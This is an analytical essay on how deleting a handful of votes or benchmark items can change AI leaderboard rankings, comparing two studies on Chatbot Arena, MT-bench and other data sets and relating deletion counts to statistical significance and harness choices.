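Vision Arena collects votes on answers to questions about images, and Search Arena collects votes on answers from models that can search the web. The basketball data cover the 50 teams with the most games across all NBA seasons. The tennis data cover matches from 2020 to 2024 among the ten top-ranked men of 2024.

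On all four sites where visitors vote, deleting at most a quarter of 1 percent of the votes was enough to change the leader. MT-bench is the only AI benchmark that required deleting more than 1 percent. Tennis also required more than 1 percent, but this was only six matches because the data set is small.

The NBA figure probably overstates the number of games. Of the 17 deleted rows, 14 form seven pairs of consecutive rows, which suggests that the file lists each game twice, once for each team. If so, the 17 rows come from ten games.

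Deleting a single vote, the smallest possible deletion, can reverse the order of two models lower in the Chatbot Arena ranking. Deleting one win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7b-instruct swapped those two models in 10th and 11th place. Deleting one loss to Vicuna-13b lifted a Nous-Hermes model from 21st to 20th place.

The two-vote result comes from old Chatbot Arena votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, released them for a contest in predicting people's preferences and named GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, Gemini and Mistral among the models. Developers have since replaced all of these with several newer generations, so the result does not show how many votes would change the leader today.

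### The two votes that decided first place

In both votes, a GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker one. In the first, a visitor asked how to package Python classes for pip, a standard tool for installing Python software. The GPT-4 model explained each step with code, from organising the files to publishing the package. The visitor preferred Vicuna-13b's shorter outline, which broke off before the end.

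The other visitor, a computer science student, wanted creative C++ projects to put on a CV. The GPT-4 model suggested a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine, among others. Stripedhyena-nous-7b listed chatbots, image recognition and similar projects, few of which have much to do with C++. The student voted for Stripedhyena's list.

Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare each pair of answers. It chose the GPT-4 answer both times, scoring the pairs 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 means that one answer is clearly better. They suggest that the two votes are outliers that differ from what most visitors would choose. This is plausible, but the check was weak because the GPT-4 answer came first in both prompts, and a judge that tends to favour the first answer would have given the same verdicts.

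A search for influential votes will often return upsets even when voters are careful, because upsets have large residuals. A model with an 80 percent chance of winning should still lose one comparison in five. Deleting any other win by Vicuna-13b over the same GPT-4 model would have had the same effect as deleting the first of these two votes.

The paper is inconsistent about which of the two GPT-4 models originally led. Its main results describe GPT-4-0125-preview as the leader, but its appendix prints both losing answers under that name. The model that lost the two votes must have started second, so if the appendix is right, GPT-4-1106-preview led.

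Two details support the appendix. In its account of the top-five test, GPT-4-1106-preview is first before any deletion. GPT-4-1106-preview was also in more comparisons than any other model, so one vote should move its score less than it would move GPT-4-0125-preview's. If GPT-4-1106-preview had been the runner-up, deleting a direct loss to the leader should have narrowed the gap more than deleting a loss to a weak model, because a direct vote affects both scores, and the search would have picked direct votes.

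Other parts of the paper agree with the main results, but it ranks Vicuna-13b 22nd in one place and 43rd in another. Anyone citing the result by model name should check the public file first.

### How much a close rival matters

The top two models in these data are successive preview releases of GPT-4, so a narrow gap between them is unsurprising. To test how much this gap mattered, Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving GPT-4-1106-preview and ran the search again. The number of deletions needed to change first place rose from 2 to 38. When they removed all votes involving the models in second to fifth place, the number rose to 63.

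The voters and the kinds of prompts stayed the same in this experiment, so a different type of judge cannot explain the increase. The smaller data set cannot explain it either, because with fewer votes on the leader, each vote has more influence, which should make first place easier to change.

Even 63 votes are only about 0.1 percent of the original 57,477. Huang and colleagues used that original total as the denominator, so the percentage would be somewhat higher as a share of the votes that remained. Across their data sets, they found that pairs of models with smaller score gaps tended to need fewer deletions to reverse their order.

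### Human and AI judges

Two of the benchmarks have one set of votes from people and another from an AI judge. For Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues found these deletion counts:

| Conclusion changed | Human votes (57,477) | AI votes (49,938) |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 2 | 9 |
| Top three | 29 | 24 |
| Top five | 3 | 9 |
| Top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Top twenty | 1 | 2 |

The human ranking was easier to change at first place, the top five and the top twenty, while the AI ranking was easier to change at the top three. One deletion was enough to change the top ten in either ranking. On MT-bench, changing first place, the top three or the top five required deleting a smaller fraction of the data for the AI ranking than for the human one. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither human nor AI judges give consistently more stable rankings.

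The Chatbot Arena comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judge, because the two sets differ in size and may compare different pairs of models on different prompts, any of which could explain a difference of a few votes. The counts still show that replacing people with an AI judge did not make the ranking hard to change.

### A second study with different counts

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the first-place test on seven of the nine data sets. They also counted how many votes they had to reverse, making the recorded loser of each the winner.

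| Data set | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two studies' deletion counts match exactly on three data sets and differ on four, with a tenfold gap on WebDev Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues build on the earlier study but do not explain the differences.

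Tie handling may affect the counts, but it does not seem to explain why the two papers' results differ. The September 2025 version of Huang and colleagues' paper treated ties differently from Chatbot Arena and reported that changing the leader required removing 0.02 percent of the votes, while the later version reports 0.003 percent. However, that later version and Oyarhoseini and colleagues' paper describe equivalent rules for ties, and the two NBA counts differ even though basketball games have no ties.

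Oyarhoseini and colleagues also correct their influence scores for leverage, but on the main Chatbot Arena data this changes a typical score too little to explain the difference between 2 deletions and 5. The studies may also have filtered the Vision Arena data differently, since Oyarhoseini and colleagues report 29,849 votes, four more than Huang and colleagues.

On WebDev Arena, the number of reversed votes suggests that the search for deletions went wrong. Reversing a vote is the same as deleting it and adding the opposite result. Between two evenly matched models, these two steps have about equal effects, so reversing votes should take about half as many changes as deleting them. The ratio of deletions to reversals is exactly 2 on MT-bench, Vision Arena and the tennis data, 15 on WebDev Arena, and between 1.5 and 1.7 on the other data sets. If WebDev Arena needed only the 18 deletions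 found by Huang and colleagues, instead of 179 deletions, its ratio would be 1.5, in line with the other data sets.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues' results for adding votes raise a similar doubt. With two competitors, adding k wins for B puts B ahead exactly when deleting k of A's wins does. On MT-bench, deleting 92 votes changed the leader, so adding a similar number should too. But they found no change after adding up to 5 percent of the total, or 167 votes, and labelled the ranking "robust". Their search may run out of votes to add. Six models form 15 pairs, so if the search can add each result for each pair only once, it has 30 votes to choose from.

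Refitting each of Oyarhoseini and colleagues' data sets once, without the votes that Huang and colleagues list, would show whether the lower counts hold for both studies.

### Disturbing the whole ranking

A change in first place can leave nearly all of the ranking intact. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also chose votes to disrupt the whole ranking of 64 Chatbot Arena models. Their rank correlations imply that deleting 30 votes changed the order of about 6 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and that reversing 30 votes changed about 15. In the tennis ranking, by contrast, reversing 30 of the 278 results left almost no relationship between the old and new orders.

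Removing a whole model can have broader effects. For each data set, Oyarhoseini and colleagues predicted which model, player or team most influenced the overall order, removed all of its results and refitted the ranking. They compared the order of the remaining competitors before and after the removal.

| Data set | Results removed | Competitors that moved | Largest move | Changes in top-ten membership |
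|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 4 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0 |
| ATP tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 places | 2 |
| MT-bench, experts | 30.3% | 0 | None | 0 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing one model changed the ranks of 28 of the other 63. The rank correlation implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs changed order, so most of these changes must have been small. Removing a model can reorder the others because models that rarely met are compared mainly through shared opponents.

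A model's influence on the overall order matters when a leaderboard's operators retire old models and drop their votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that models with more votes tended to have more influence, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). The NBA result is an exception, since the removed team played only 0.5 percent of the games.

### Why MT-bench is harder to change

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. According to LMSYS (2023), most of the judges were graduate students with expertise in the questions' subjects. They compared answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Deleting 92 of the judges' votes moved Claude-v1 into first place, ahead of GPT-4.

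Expert judges can account for only a small part of the difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. With an AI judge on both benchmarks, the deletion fraction was still 90 times as large on MT-bench (1.67 percent) as on Chatbot Arena (0.018 percent). On MT-bench, the fraction was only 1.6 times as large with expert judges as with the AI judge.

The number of models explains more of the difference. Chatbot Arena has 64 models, so most of its votes involve neither of the top two but still count in the total. Dividing the deletions by the average number of votes per model reduces this distortion. That average is about 1,118 for the experts' votes on MT-bench and 1,796 for the visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. The 92 deletions on MT-bench are 8.2 percent of its average, and the 2 on Chatbot Arena are 0.11 percent, which reduces the difference from nearly 800-fold to about 74-fold.

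Much of the remaining difference seems to come from the gap between the leader and its rivals. MT-bench has no pair of near-identical models at the top like the two GPT-4 previews. When Huang and colleagues removed the four closest rivals from the Chatbot Arena data, the 63 deletions needed were about 3.5 percent of the average number of votes per model. That is less than half of MT-bench's 8.2 percent, but much closer to it than 0.11 percent is. The calculation is rough because it uses the average from before the four models' votes were removed.

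MT-bench's ordering is also much easier to change where its models are closer. Oyarhoseini and colleagues swapped the second- and third-placed models by deleting only 13 votes, or 0.39 percent. They chose this pair because it was the hardest to separate after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Changing first place took 92 deletions with the same judges and questions, so GPT-4's larger lead must explain much of that number. Huang and colleagues needed 110 deletions to change the top five, which means moving the last-placed model up.

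Better judging could still matter by widening the score gaps. Suppose careful judges prefer A to B in 70 percent of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.85. If half of them voted at random instead, A would win only 60 percent, and the gap would shrink to 0.41. Questions that expose real differences between models could also widen the gap. To separate these effects from the choice of models, researchers would need experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same models on both sets of prompts.

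The 42 votes per question do not by themselves explain the higher fraction. If MT-bench recorded every vote twice, the deletion count and the total would both double, leaving the fraction unchanged. But the deleted votes seem to overlap. In Huang and colleagues' list of the 92 deleted expert votes, 49 are in rows directly next to another deleted vote, compared with about five expected if the 92 were chosen at random. The neighbouring rows may record different people's judgments of the same two answers, or one person's judgments of related answers.

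Both studies delete votes, so neither measures how many of MT-bench's 80 questions an analyst would have to remove to change its leader. The AI-judged data could provide an exact answer. Its 2,400 votes equal 80 questions times 15 pairs of models times two turns of conversation, which suggests that the AI judge compared every pair on every question in both turns. The row numbers of the 40 deleted votes support this, because 33 of them leave a remainder of 12 or 13 when divided by 30. That would happen if the file listed the same 30 comparisons in the same order for each question and those 33 votes all involved the same pair of models.

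If the file has this layout, the 40 votes come from 27 questions. Deleting those questions entirely would also remove votes against GPT-4, so the leader might not change, and a different, smaller set of questions might change it. But because the comparisons are balanced, the analyst could find the minimum by sorting the questions, as with graded scores.

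## Interpreting the number and fraction of items needed

A small deletion fraction does not mean that a lead arose by chance. Two leads can need the same number of deletions even though one is strong evidence that model A is better and the other is weak.

### The deletion fraction and statistical significance

A significance test asks how often two equally good models would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. When both models answer the same right-or-wrong items, analysts often use McNemar's test, which looks only at the discordant items. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. When only A is right on b items and only B is right on c, the test computes:

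z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The numerator is A's lead, and the denominator is the standard deviation the lead would have if coin tosses decided it. By convention, a lead is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5 percent of the time when the models are equally good.

In the low-disagreement version of the running example, A wins the discordant items by 25 to 5, and z is 3.65. Equally good models would produce a lead this large about once in 3,000 benchmarks. In the high-disagreement version, A wins by 190 to 170, z is 1.05, and equally good models would produce a lead this large about three times in ten. Putting B ahead takes 21 deletions in both versions, because the deletion count depends only on b − c. The test also depends on b + c, because each additional discordant item adds chance variation to the lead.

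A highly significant lead can also have a very small deletion fraction. Suppose a benchmark has 100,000 items, A's accuracy is 0.5 percentage points higher than B's, and the models disagree on 10 percent of the items. A then wins the discordant items by 5,250 to 4,750, and z is 500/√10,000, or 5. Equally good models would produce a lead this large less than once in a million benchmarks. But deleting 501 of the items that only A answered correctly, or 0.5 percent of the benchmark, still puts B ahead.

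For a benchmark of N items, if the accuracy gap is g and the share of discordant items is q, then z equals g√(N/q) and the deletion fraction equals g + 1/N. In the table, g stays at 0.5 percent and q at 10 percent while N increases.

| Items | A's lead | z | Deletions needed | Deletion fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 51 | 0.51% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 501 | 0.501% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 15.8 | 5,001 | 0.5001% |

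Adding items to the benchmark makes it clearer that model A is better, but the fraction that must be removed to reverse the ordering stays almost the same, because A is better by only half a point.

The same pattern occurs in economics. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed the effects on the health of 23,741 people who answered a survey a year later. Most of the effects had p-values well below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce effects that large. But for most of them, removing less than 1 percent of the respondents produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. In one case, removing less than 0.05 percent, or at most 11 people, changed whether the result was significant.

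### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues explain these results with three quantities. N is the number of data points, and α is the fraction the analyst may delete.

- The *signal* is the change in the estimate that would reverse the conclusion. For a ranking, this is the score gap.
- The *noise* is the square root of N times the sum of the squared influence scores. It estimates how much the result would vary between samples, multiplied by √N so that it does not shrink as data accumulate.
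- The *shape* is the sum of the αN largest positive influence scores, divided by the noise. It measures how far the influence is concentrated in the data points that the analyst would delete.

Multiplying the noise by the shape gives the largest change that the influence scores predict from deleting a fraction α of the data. The approximation therefore predicts a reversal when:

signal / noise ≤ shape

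Significance depends on the same ratio. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate, equals the noise divided by √N. A lead is therefore significant when:

signal / noise > 1.96 / √N

As N grows, 1.96/√N falls towards zero, so any real difference eventually becomes significant. The shape does not fall to zero, because each influence score shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the number of points in a fixed fraction of the data grows in proportion to N, and the two effects cancel. If the signal is small enough that removing 1 percent of the data reverses the order, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

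For α of 1 percent, Broderick and colleagues calculated a shape of 0.0266 when the influence scores follow a normal distribution. The significance threshold of 1.96/√N falls below 0.0266 once N exceeds about 5,400, so above that size a result can be significant and still reverse when the analyst deletes 1 percent of the data. The shape is largest, at 0.0995, when all the deleted points have equal influence. For the Cauchy distribution, which has many extreme values, it is only 0.0022. Extreme values still make a result easier to reverse, because they greatly increase the noise.

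For accuracy on a complete grid, the signal is the accuracy gap. An item's influence score is (d − g)/N, where d is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they agree. The running example then gives these values:

| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noise | 0.172 | 0.600 |
| Signal / noise | 0.1163 | 0.0334 |
| 1.96 / √N | 0.0620 | 0.0620 |
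| Shape for 20 deletions | 0.1139 | 0.0327 |
| Shape for 21 deletions | 0.1196 | 0.0343 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is above 0.0620 in the low-disagreement version and below it in the high-disagreement version, so only the first lead is significant. In both versions, the ratio falls between the shapes for 20 and 21 deletions, so the theory correctly predicts that 21 deletions are needed.

For accuracy, the number of disagreements affects significance but not the deletion count, because the noise cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio is 3.5 times as large in the low-disagreement version, but so is the shape, because fewer discordant items carry all the influence. Broderick and colleagues conclude that the ratio is the main influence on the deletion fraction, but this does not hold for accuracy because their reasoning relies on the shape varying little, as it does among common distributions.

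The theory also predicts that as a benchmark grows, a finding of no significant difference can be overturned by deleting a smaller fraction of its items. Suppose A and B each win 50 of 100 discordant items on a 1,000-item benchmark. Deleting 18 of A's wins, or 1.8 percent of the items, gives B a significant lead. On a 100,000-item benchmark where each model wins 5,000 of 10,000 discordant items, the same result takes 195 deletions, or about 0.2 percent of the items.

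### A baseline for equally good models

A deletion count is easier to interpret next to the number of deletions needed to reverse the order of two equally good models. If such models have D discordant items, A's lead behaves like the difference between heads and tails in D fair coin tosses, and its average size in either direction is about 0.8√D. With 360 discordant items, the average lead is about 15, so reversing the order takes about 16 deletions on average. The 21 deletions in the high-disagreement version are therefore not much more than the average for equally good models. With 30 discordant items, the average lead is only about 4, so 21 deletions is far above the average for equally good models.

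As a fraction of the benchmark, the average lead is about 0.8√(q/N). When the models disagree on 36 percent of the items, this is 1.5 percent for 1,000 items and 0.15 percent for 100,000. A small fraction of a large benchmark may therefore be well above what luck would produce.

The baseline is lower when the leader and runner-up are the top two of many models. Suppose all the models are equally good and each pair has 360 discordant items. If their totals are roughly normally distributed, the average lead of first place over second falls from 15 correct answers with two models to about 7 with ten and 5 with fifty. With more models, more scores fall near the top, so the runner-up is usually close behind. Real models are not equally good, but when many have similar ability, reversing the top two will often take few deletions for the same reason.

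For graded scores on a complete grid, an analyst can simulate the baseline by swapping A's and B's scores on each item with probability 1/2, computing the new deletion count, and repeating this many times. The swaps preserve how much the two models differ on each item and change only which model scores higher.

For a Bradley–Terry ranking from sparse comparisons, the simulation takes five steps:

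1. Fit the model with A and B forced to have the same score, by adding their two columns in the data table together.
2. For each recorded vote, keep the two models that met and draw a new winner using the fitted probability. A vote between A and B becomes a fair coin toss.
3. Refit the usual model to the simulated votes, with separate scores for A and B.
4. Find the smallest deletion that reverses their order, whichever of them leads, using the same search as for the real data.
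5. Repeat about 1,000 times and see where the real count falls among the simulated ones.

The analyst can keep the recorded ties or draw ties from a model that assigns them a probability. If many votes concern the same item, simulated results will vary too little when each vote is drawn independently, so the analyst should add a random effect for each item that makes votes on it tend to agree. To test first place, the first step should give every plausible contender the same score, and the search should consider every rival. At three minutes per search, 1,000 repetitions would take about 50 hours on one computer, but they can run in parallel.

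For a rough baseline on Chatbot Arena, suppose two equally good models each have 1,796 votes, the average in Huang and colleagues' main data set, all against closely matched opponents. The standard error of their score gap is about √(8/1,796), or 0.067, so luck would produce an average gap of about 0.053. Deleting a loss in an even match changes the gap by about 2/1,796, or 0.0011, so reversing the order takes about 48 deletions. If enough of the losses are upsets, which have up to twice as much influence, 24 may be enough. The two deletions that changed first place are well below both figures. But equally good models will sometimes finish almost level, so a count this low adds nothing to the conclusion that the votes do not separate the two models.

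This baseline tests whether A is better than B. Testing whether a few votes have more influence than they should, perhaps because of careless voters, requires a different baseline. For linear regression, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives the distribution of the greatest influence any set of points would have through ordinary sampling variation. It is a Fréchet distribution if the size of the set stays fixed as the data grow, and a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are much rarer, if the set grows with the data. An analyst can compare the observed influence with the relevant distribution to test whether it is excessive.

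These formulas do not cover Bradley–Terry rankings, but the analyst can answer the same question by simulation. The analyst draws new winners from the original fit, without forcing A and B to be equal. A statistic such as the combined influence of the ten most influential votes can then be compared between the simulated and real data. When two models' scores are close, the deletion count can be tiny even if no vote is unusually influential.

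### Deleting votes at random

Huang and colleagues also deleted 1 percent of the votes or matches at random from each of their nine data sets, repeating this 100 times. On Chatbot Arena with human votes, the same model stayed in first place in 77 of the 100 trials. In the other eight data sets, the leader never changed. When they deleted only 0.1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 57, the leader stayed in first place in 97 percent of the trials.

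Two chosen deletions are enough to change the leader, while 574 random ones usually leave it in place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found a similar contrast for the whole ranking, which barely changed when they deleted up to 30 votes at random. However, surviving random deletion is weak evidence that a lead is real, because removing 1 percent of the data at random disturbs a ranking much less than drawing a new sample would.

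Deleting a random fraction α of the items typically changes the score gap by about √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors. For 1 percent of the items, this is about 0.1 standard errors. An analyst would have to delete a random half of the items to match the uncertainty from drawing a new sample, which is one standard error.

The size of the lead on Chatbot Arena can be estimated from this relationship. If the changes follow a normal distribution, keeping the leader in 77 percent of trials implies a lead of about 0.07 standard errors, well below the 1.96 required for significance. A lead of this size should survive 99 percent of random deletions of 0.1 percent of the data, close to the observed 97 percent.

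The perfect results elsewhere show only that the leads were not very small. A lead of 0.3 standard errors would survive all 100 trials about 87 percent of the time, but two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large about three-quarters of the time. In the high-disagreement version of the running example, A leads by 20, so it would stay ahead in every trial that deleted 10 of the 1,000 items, even though its lead could easily be luck.

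### Rankings with confidence intervals

An analyst can include uncertainty in the conclusion being tested by counting the deletions needed to change which leads are statistically significant. This count distinguishes the two versions of the running example. The table uses McNemar's z with a cutoff of 1.96.

| Result after deletion | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead is no longer significant | 12 | Already true |
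| B is ahead | 21 | 21 |
| B is significantly ahead | 25 | 55 |

In the low-disagreement version, the last row requires deleting all 25 of A's wins, which leaves B ahead 5–0. Even that lead would not be significant under an exact test, because two equally good models would split 5–0 in one direction or the other about 6 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested first place in Chatbot Arena's interval-based ranking, in which several models can share a rank. They computed the intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded votes and refits the ranking to each. They chose votes with their usual method, deleted them, and recomputed the intervals.

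| Data set | Judge | Deletions that changed the top group | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 29 | 0.05% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 25 | 0.10% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 75 | 0.15% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 125 | 0.42% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 160 | 1.52% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues give 4.00 percent for the AI-judged MT-bench votes, but 40 of 2,400 is 1.67 percent, the figure they give elsewhere in the paper.

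Any model joining or leaving the top group is treated as a change, so these counts do not always mean that another model overtook the leader. A new model joined the group on Search Arena, Vision Arena and Chatbot Arena with human votes, while a model dropped out on Chatbot Arena with an AI judge. After the 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena with human votes, the intervals no longer placed the new model below first place, but they did not place it above the others in the group either.

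This rule explains how Search Arena could need only 25 deletions here when an ordinary change of first place took 61. If a rival's interval lies just below the leader's, a small shift makes them overlap, while overtaking the leader requires closing the whole gap. If the top two already share first place, changing the group can take more deletions than swapping them, because the swap leaves the group unchanged.

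The counts may also be higher than necessary, because the search chose votes by their influence on the score gap and ignored their effect on the width of the intervals. On MT-bench it found the same counts as for the ordinary ranking, 40 and 92, although the conclusions are different. Bootstrap intervals also vary slightly from run to run, so an analyst should use many resamples and check that the top group stays the same when the intervals are recomputed with no votes deleted.

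Under Oyarhoseini and colleagues' stricter condition, which requires the rising model's interval to clear the falling model's, a reversal took on average 13 times as many changes to the data as an ordinary one. The average covers reversed and added votes as well as deletions. The deletion counts alone were:

| Data set | Ranks compared | Ordinary reversal | Strict reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 22nd and 23rd | 2 | 19 |
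| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 31st and 32nd | 1 | 31 |
| MT-bench, experts | 2nd and 3rd | 13 | 62 |
| NBA basketball | 8th and 9th | 2 | 46 |
| Vision Arena | 14th and 15th | 4 | 43 |
| WebDev Arena | 12th and 13th | 3 | 342 |
| ATP tennis | 8th and 9th | 1 | None found within 5% |

The strict WebDev Arena count is doubtful, like the first-place count of 179, because reversing only 23 votes met the same condition.

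For each data set, Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the neighbouring pair that was closest to meeting the strict condition at the start. Other neighbouring pairs, including first and second place, may therefore need more deletions.

A strict reversal requires the two models' 95 percent intervals to separate, which takes a larger gap than statistical significance does. If the scores have equal and independent standard errors, the gap must reach about 2.8 times its own standard error, compared with 1.96 times for an ordinary significance test. When the original gap is close to zero, nearly all the deletions go towards separating the intervals, so the strict count depends more on the intervals' width than on the original lead.

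Confidence intervals also have a weakness that deletion does not address. Their usual guarantee applies when an analyst computes them once, on a number of items fixed in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, point out that people check leaderboards repeatedly during evaluation and may stop evaluating when the order looks clear. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times during each run. Methods meant to make a false statement about rank in at most 5 percent of runs did so in 30 to 51 percent.

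Khosravi and Huo propose a method that starts with every possible ordering of the models and discards one only when the evidence against it becomes strong enough. It reports only claims that hold in every remaining ordering, such as a model being in the top three. The chance of any false claim stays within the chosen limit however often people check the results. The method requires a score from every model on each item, so it does not cover votes between pairs of models.

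### Whether any threshold is justified

Neither the 1 percent threshold that Huang and colleagues use nor Oyarhoseini and colleagues' limit of 5 percent follows from statistical theory.

A 1 percent threshold can mislead in both directions. The high-disagreement version of the running example passes because reversing the order requires removing 2.1 percent of the items, but its z is only 1.05. The 100,000-item benchmark fails at 0.5 percent, although its z is 5. When models disagree on 10 percent of the items, a 1-point accuracy gap becomes significant at about 3,800 items, so the threshold passes some leads that are not significant on smaller benchmarks and fails some that are significant on larger ones.

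Very small benchmarks automatically pass a robustness test that limits deletions to 1 percent of the questions. MT-bench has 80 questions, so deleting even one removes 1.25 percent and exceeds the limit, however close the models are. On a large leaderboard, votes on unrelated models increase the total, which can push the fraction needed to reverse the ordering below any threshold without affecting the lead.

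An analyst could instead require the deletion count to exceed, say, 95 percent of the counts in the equal-models simulation. That threshold has a clear meaning, but applying it amounts to a significance test, and the fraction of items it represents shrinks as the benchmark grows.

A fixed fraction makes more sense when it comes from a known problem with the data. If an audit shows that at most 0.5 percent of a site's votes came from automated accounts, a true minimum above 0.5 percent guarantees that deleting those votes would not reverse the order. This guarantee holds for accuracy on a complete grid, but not for the smallest count found by a search, which may be larger than the true minimum.

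The limit must also reflect whether the analyst would delete faulty items or correct their answers. Suppose up to 10 of the 1,000 answers in the running example's answer key are wrong. Deleting those items cannot reverse A's lead of 20. Correcting the key can change the lead by twice as much as deletion, because an item that counted for A may now count for B. Ten corrections could produce a tie, and an eleventh could put B ahead.

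Without a known problem of this kind, there is little basis for setting a pass mark. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep a result that a small deletion reverses, but to treat it as less likely to apply to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied. For the 100,000-item benchmark, this would mean accepting that A is better on that kind of item, but being cautious about assuming that A is better for a user whose questions are slightly different.

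## Why the result is not a general measure of robustness

A small deletion count does not show that a ranking is wrong, and a large one does not show that it is right.

### A small count does not refute the ranking

The analyst picks items for their effect on the result, so the remaining items may not resemble any benchmark that someone would build. In the low-disagreement version of the running example, the 21 deletions leave 979 items, of which A alone got only four right. In a new set of 979 questions of the same kind, A alone would get about 24 right, and the chance of four or fewer is about one in three million. In the high-disagreement version, the deletions leave 169 items that A alone got right. A new set would have about 186, and the chance of 169 or fewer is about 9 percent. The deletion count is 21 in both versions, but only the second reduced benchmark looks like one that could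 have arisen by chance.

The deleted items also need not be flawed. A answered all 21 correctly and B did not, which is valid evidence in A's favour.

### When the defence of the test holds

Broderick and colleagues treat a small count as a warning about applying a result to different populations, not as a refutation of the result. They add that a conclusion based on a few data points is more vulnerable to corrupted data and mistakes in the analysis.

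Standard errors do not measure how sensitive a result is to dropping a few data points, as Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) point out for studies of gene activity in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* Standard errors and significance tests assume that the data represent the target population without bias. This assumption can fail even for cells from a single laboratory line, which are meant to be alike but differ in incidental ways. Huang and colleagues note a similar problem with model leaderboards, where similar people may vote on several prompts and the choice of prompts may be biased. A confirmed deletion count describes only the data at hand, so it does not depend on how the votes arose.

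This defence is strongest when the removed items share a feature that a user's work could lack. If all 21 are about tax law, the work of a user who never asks about tax law is close to the reduced benchmark. If they come from many subjects and have nothing in common except that A got them right, an ordinary change in the user's work is unlikely to remove them all and leave the rest.

Deletion also doesn't account for kinds of question that a user's work may include but the benchmark lacks. Replacing 11 questions that only A can answer with 11 that only B can answer would put B ahead, just as 11 corrections to the answer key would. A deletion count of 21 therefore doesn't guarantee that A stays ahead when 20 questions in 1,000 are different.

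### A large count does not confirm the ranking

All the items in a benchmark usually share a prompt format, grading software or judge. If one of these favours A, it may do so on hundreds of items, and A will keep its lead after any small deletion.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much a ranking depends on the harness, the software that presents questions to a model and reads its answers. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 configurations. Twenty-four combined four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options. In the other two, the models did not write an answer, and the harness chose the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. An evaluator might reasonably choose any of the 26, and none was designed to make a model fail.

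Four models ranked first in at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b led in 16 configurations, by a median of 181.5 items, and qwen3-14b led in 8, by a median of 98.5. The other two led once each, llama3.3-70b by one item and mixtral-8x7b by three.

Because every model answered every item, the exact number of items that must be deleted to change first place is one more than the lead. The table shows the four prompt formats with the options in their original order, followed by the two configurations that use probabilities.

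| Configuration | First place | Second place | Lead | Deletions needed | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 176 | 177 | 4.8% |
| Letters in parentheses | gemma4-31b | qwen3-32b | 240 | 241 | 6.6% |
| Digits | qwen3-14b | qwen3-32b | 91 | 92 | 2.5% |
| Longer instruction | gemma4-31b | qwen3-14b | 14 | 15 | 0.4% |
| Probability, plain question | llama3.3-70b | mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 2 | 0.05% |
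| Probability, labelled question | mixtral-8x7b | llama3.3-70b | 3 | 4 | 0.1% |

The rankings with letters and with digits would all pass a 1 percent threshold, but they have different winners. With digits, Gemma4-31b ranks below second place regardless of the order of the options.

The letter format may be preferable to the digit format. The best score falls from 88 percent with letters and full stops to 63 percent with digits. The software allowed only very short answers and counted unreadable ones as wrong, and Parupudi did not separate these from real mistakes. The digit ranking may therefore partly measure how well models follow a format. The deletion count is high under both formats, so an analyst would have to examine the answers to discover this.

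Parupudi also compared neighbouring models using only the items on which each model's result was the same under all 26 configurations. The top two models in the first row of the table differed on one such item. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because only 75 items, or 2 percent, met the condition.

The deletion test also fails to detect contamination, in which a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, and more contamination makes the ranking appear more robust. Suppose A and B can each answer 60 percent of 1,000 questions, but A has also memorised the answers to 300. A would otherwise have missed about 120 of those, so it leads by about 120 and the deletion count is about 121. If A had memorised 600 answers, the count would be about 241.

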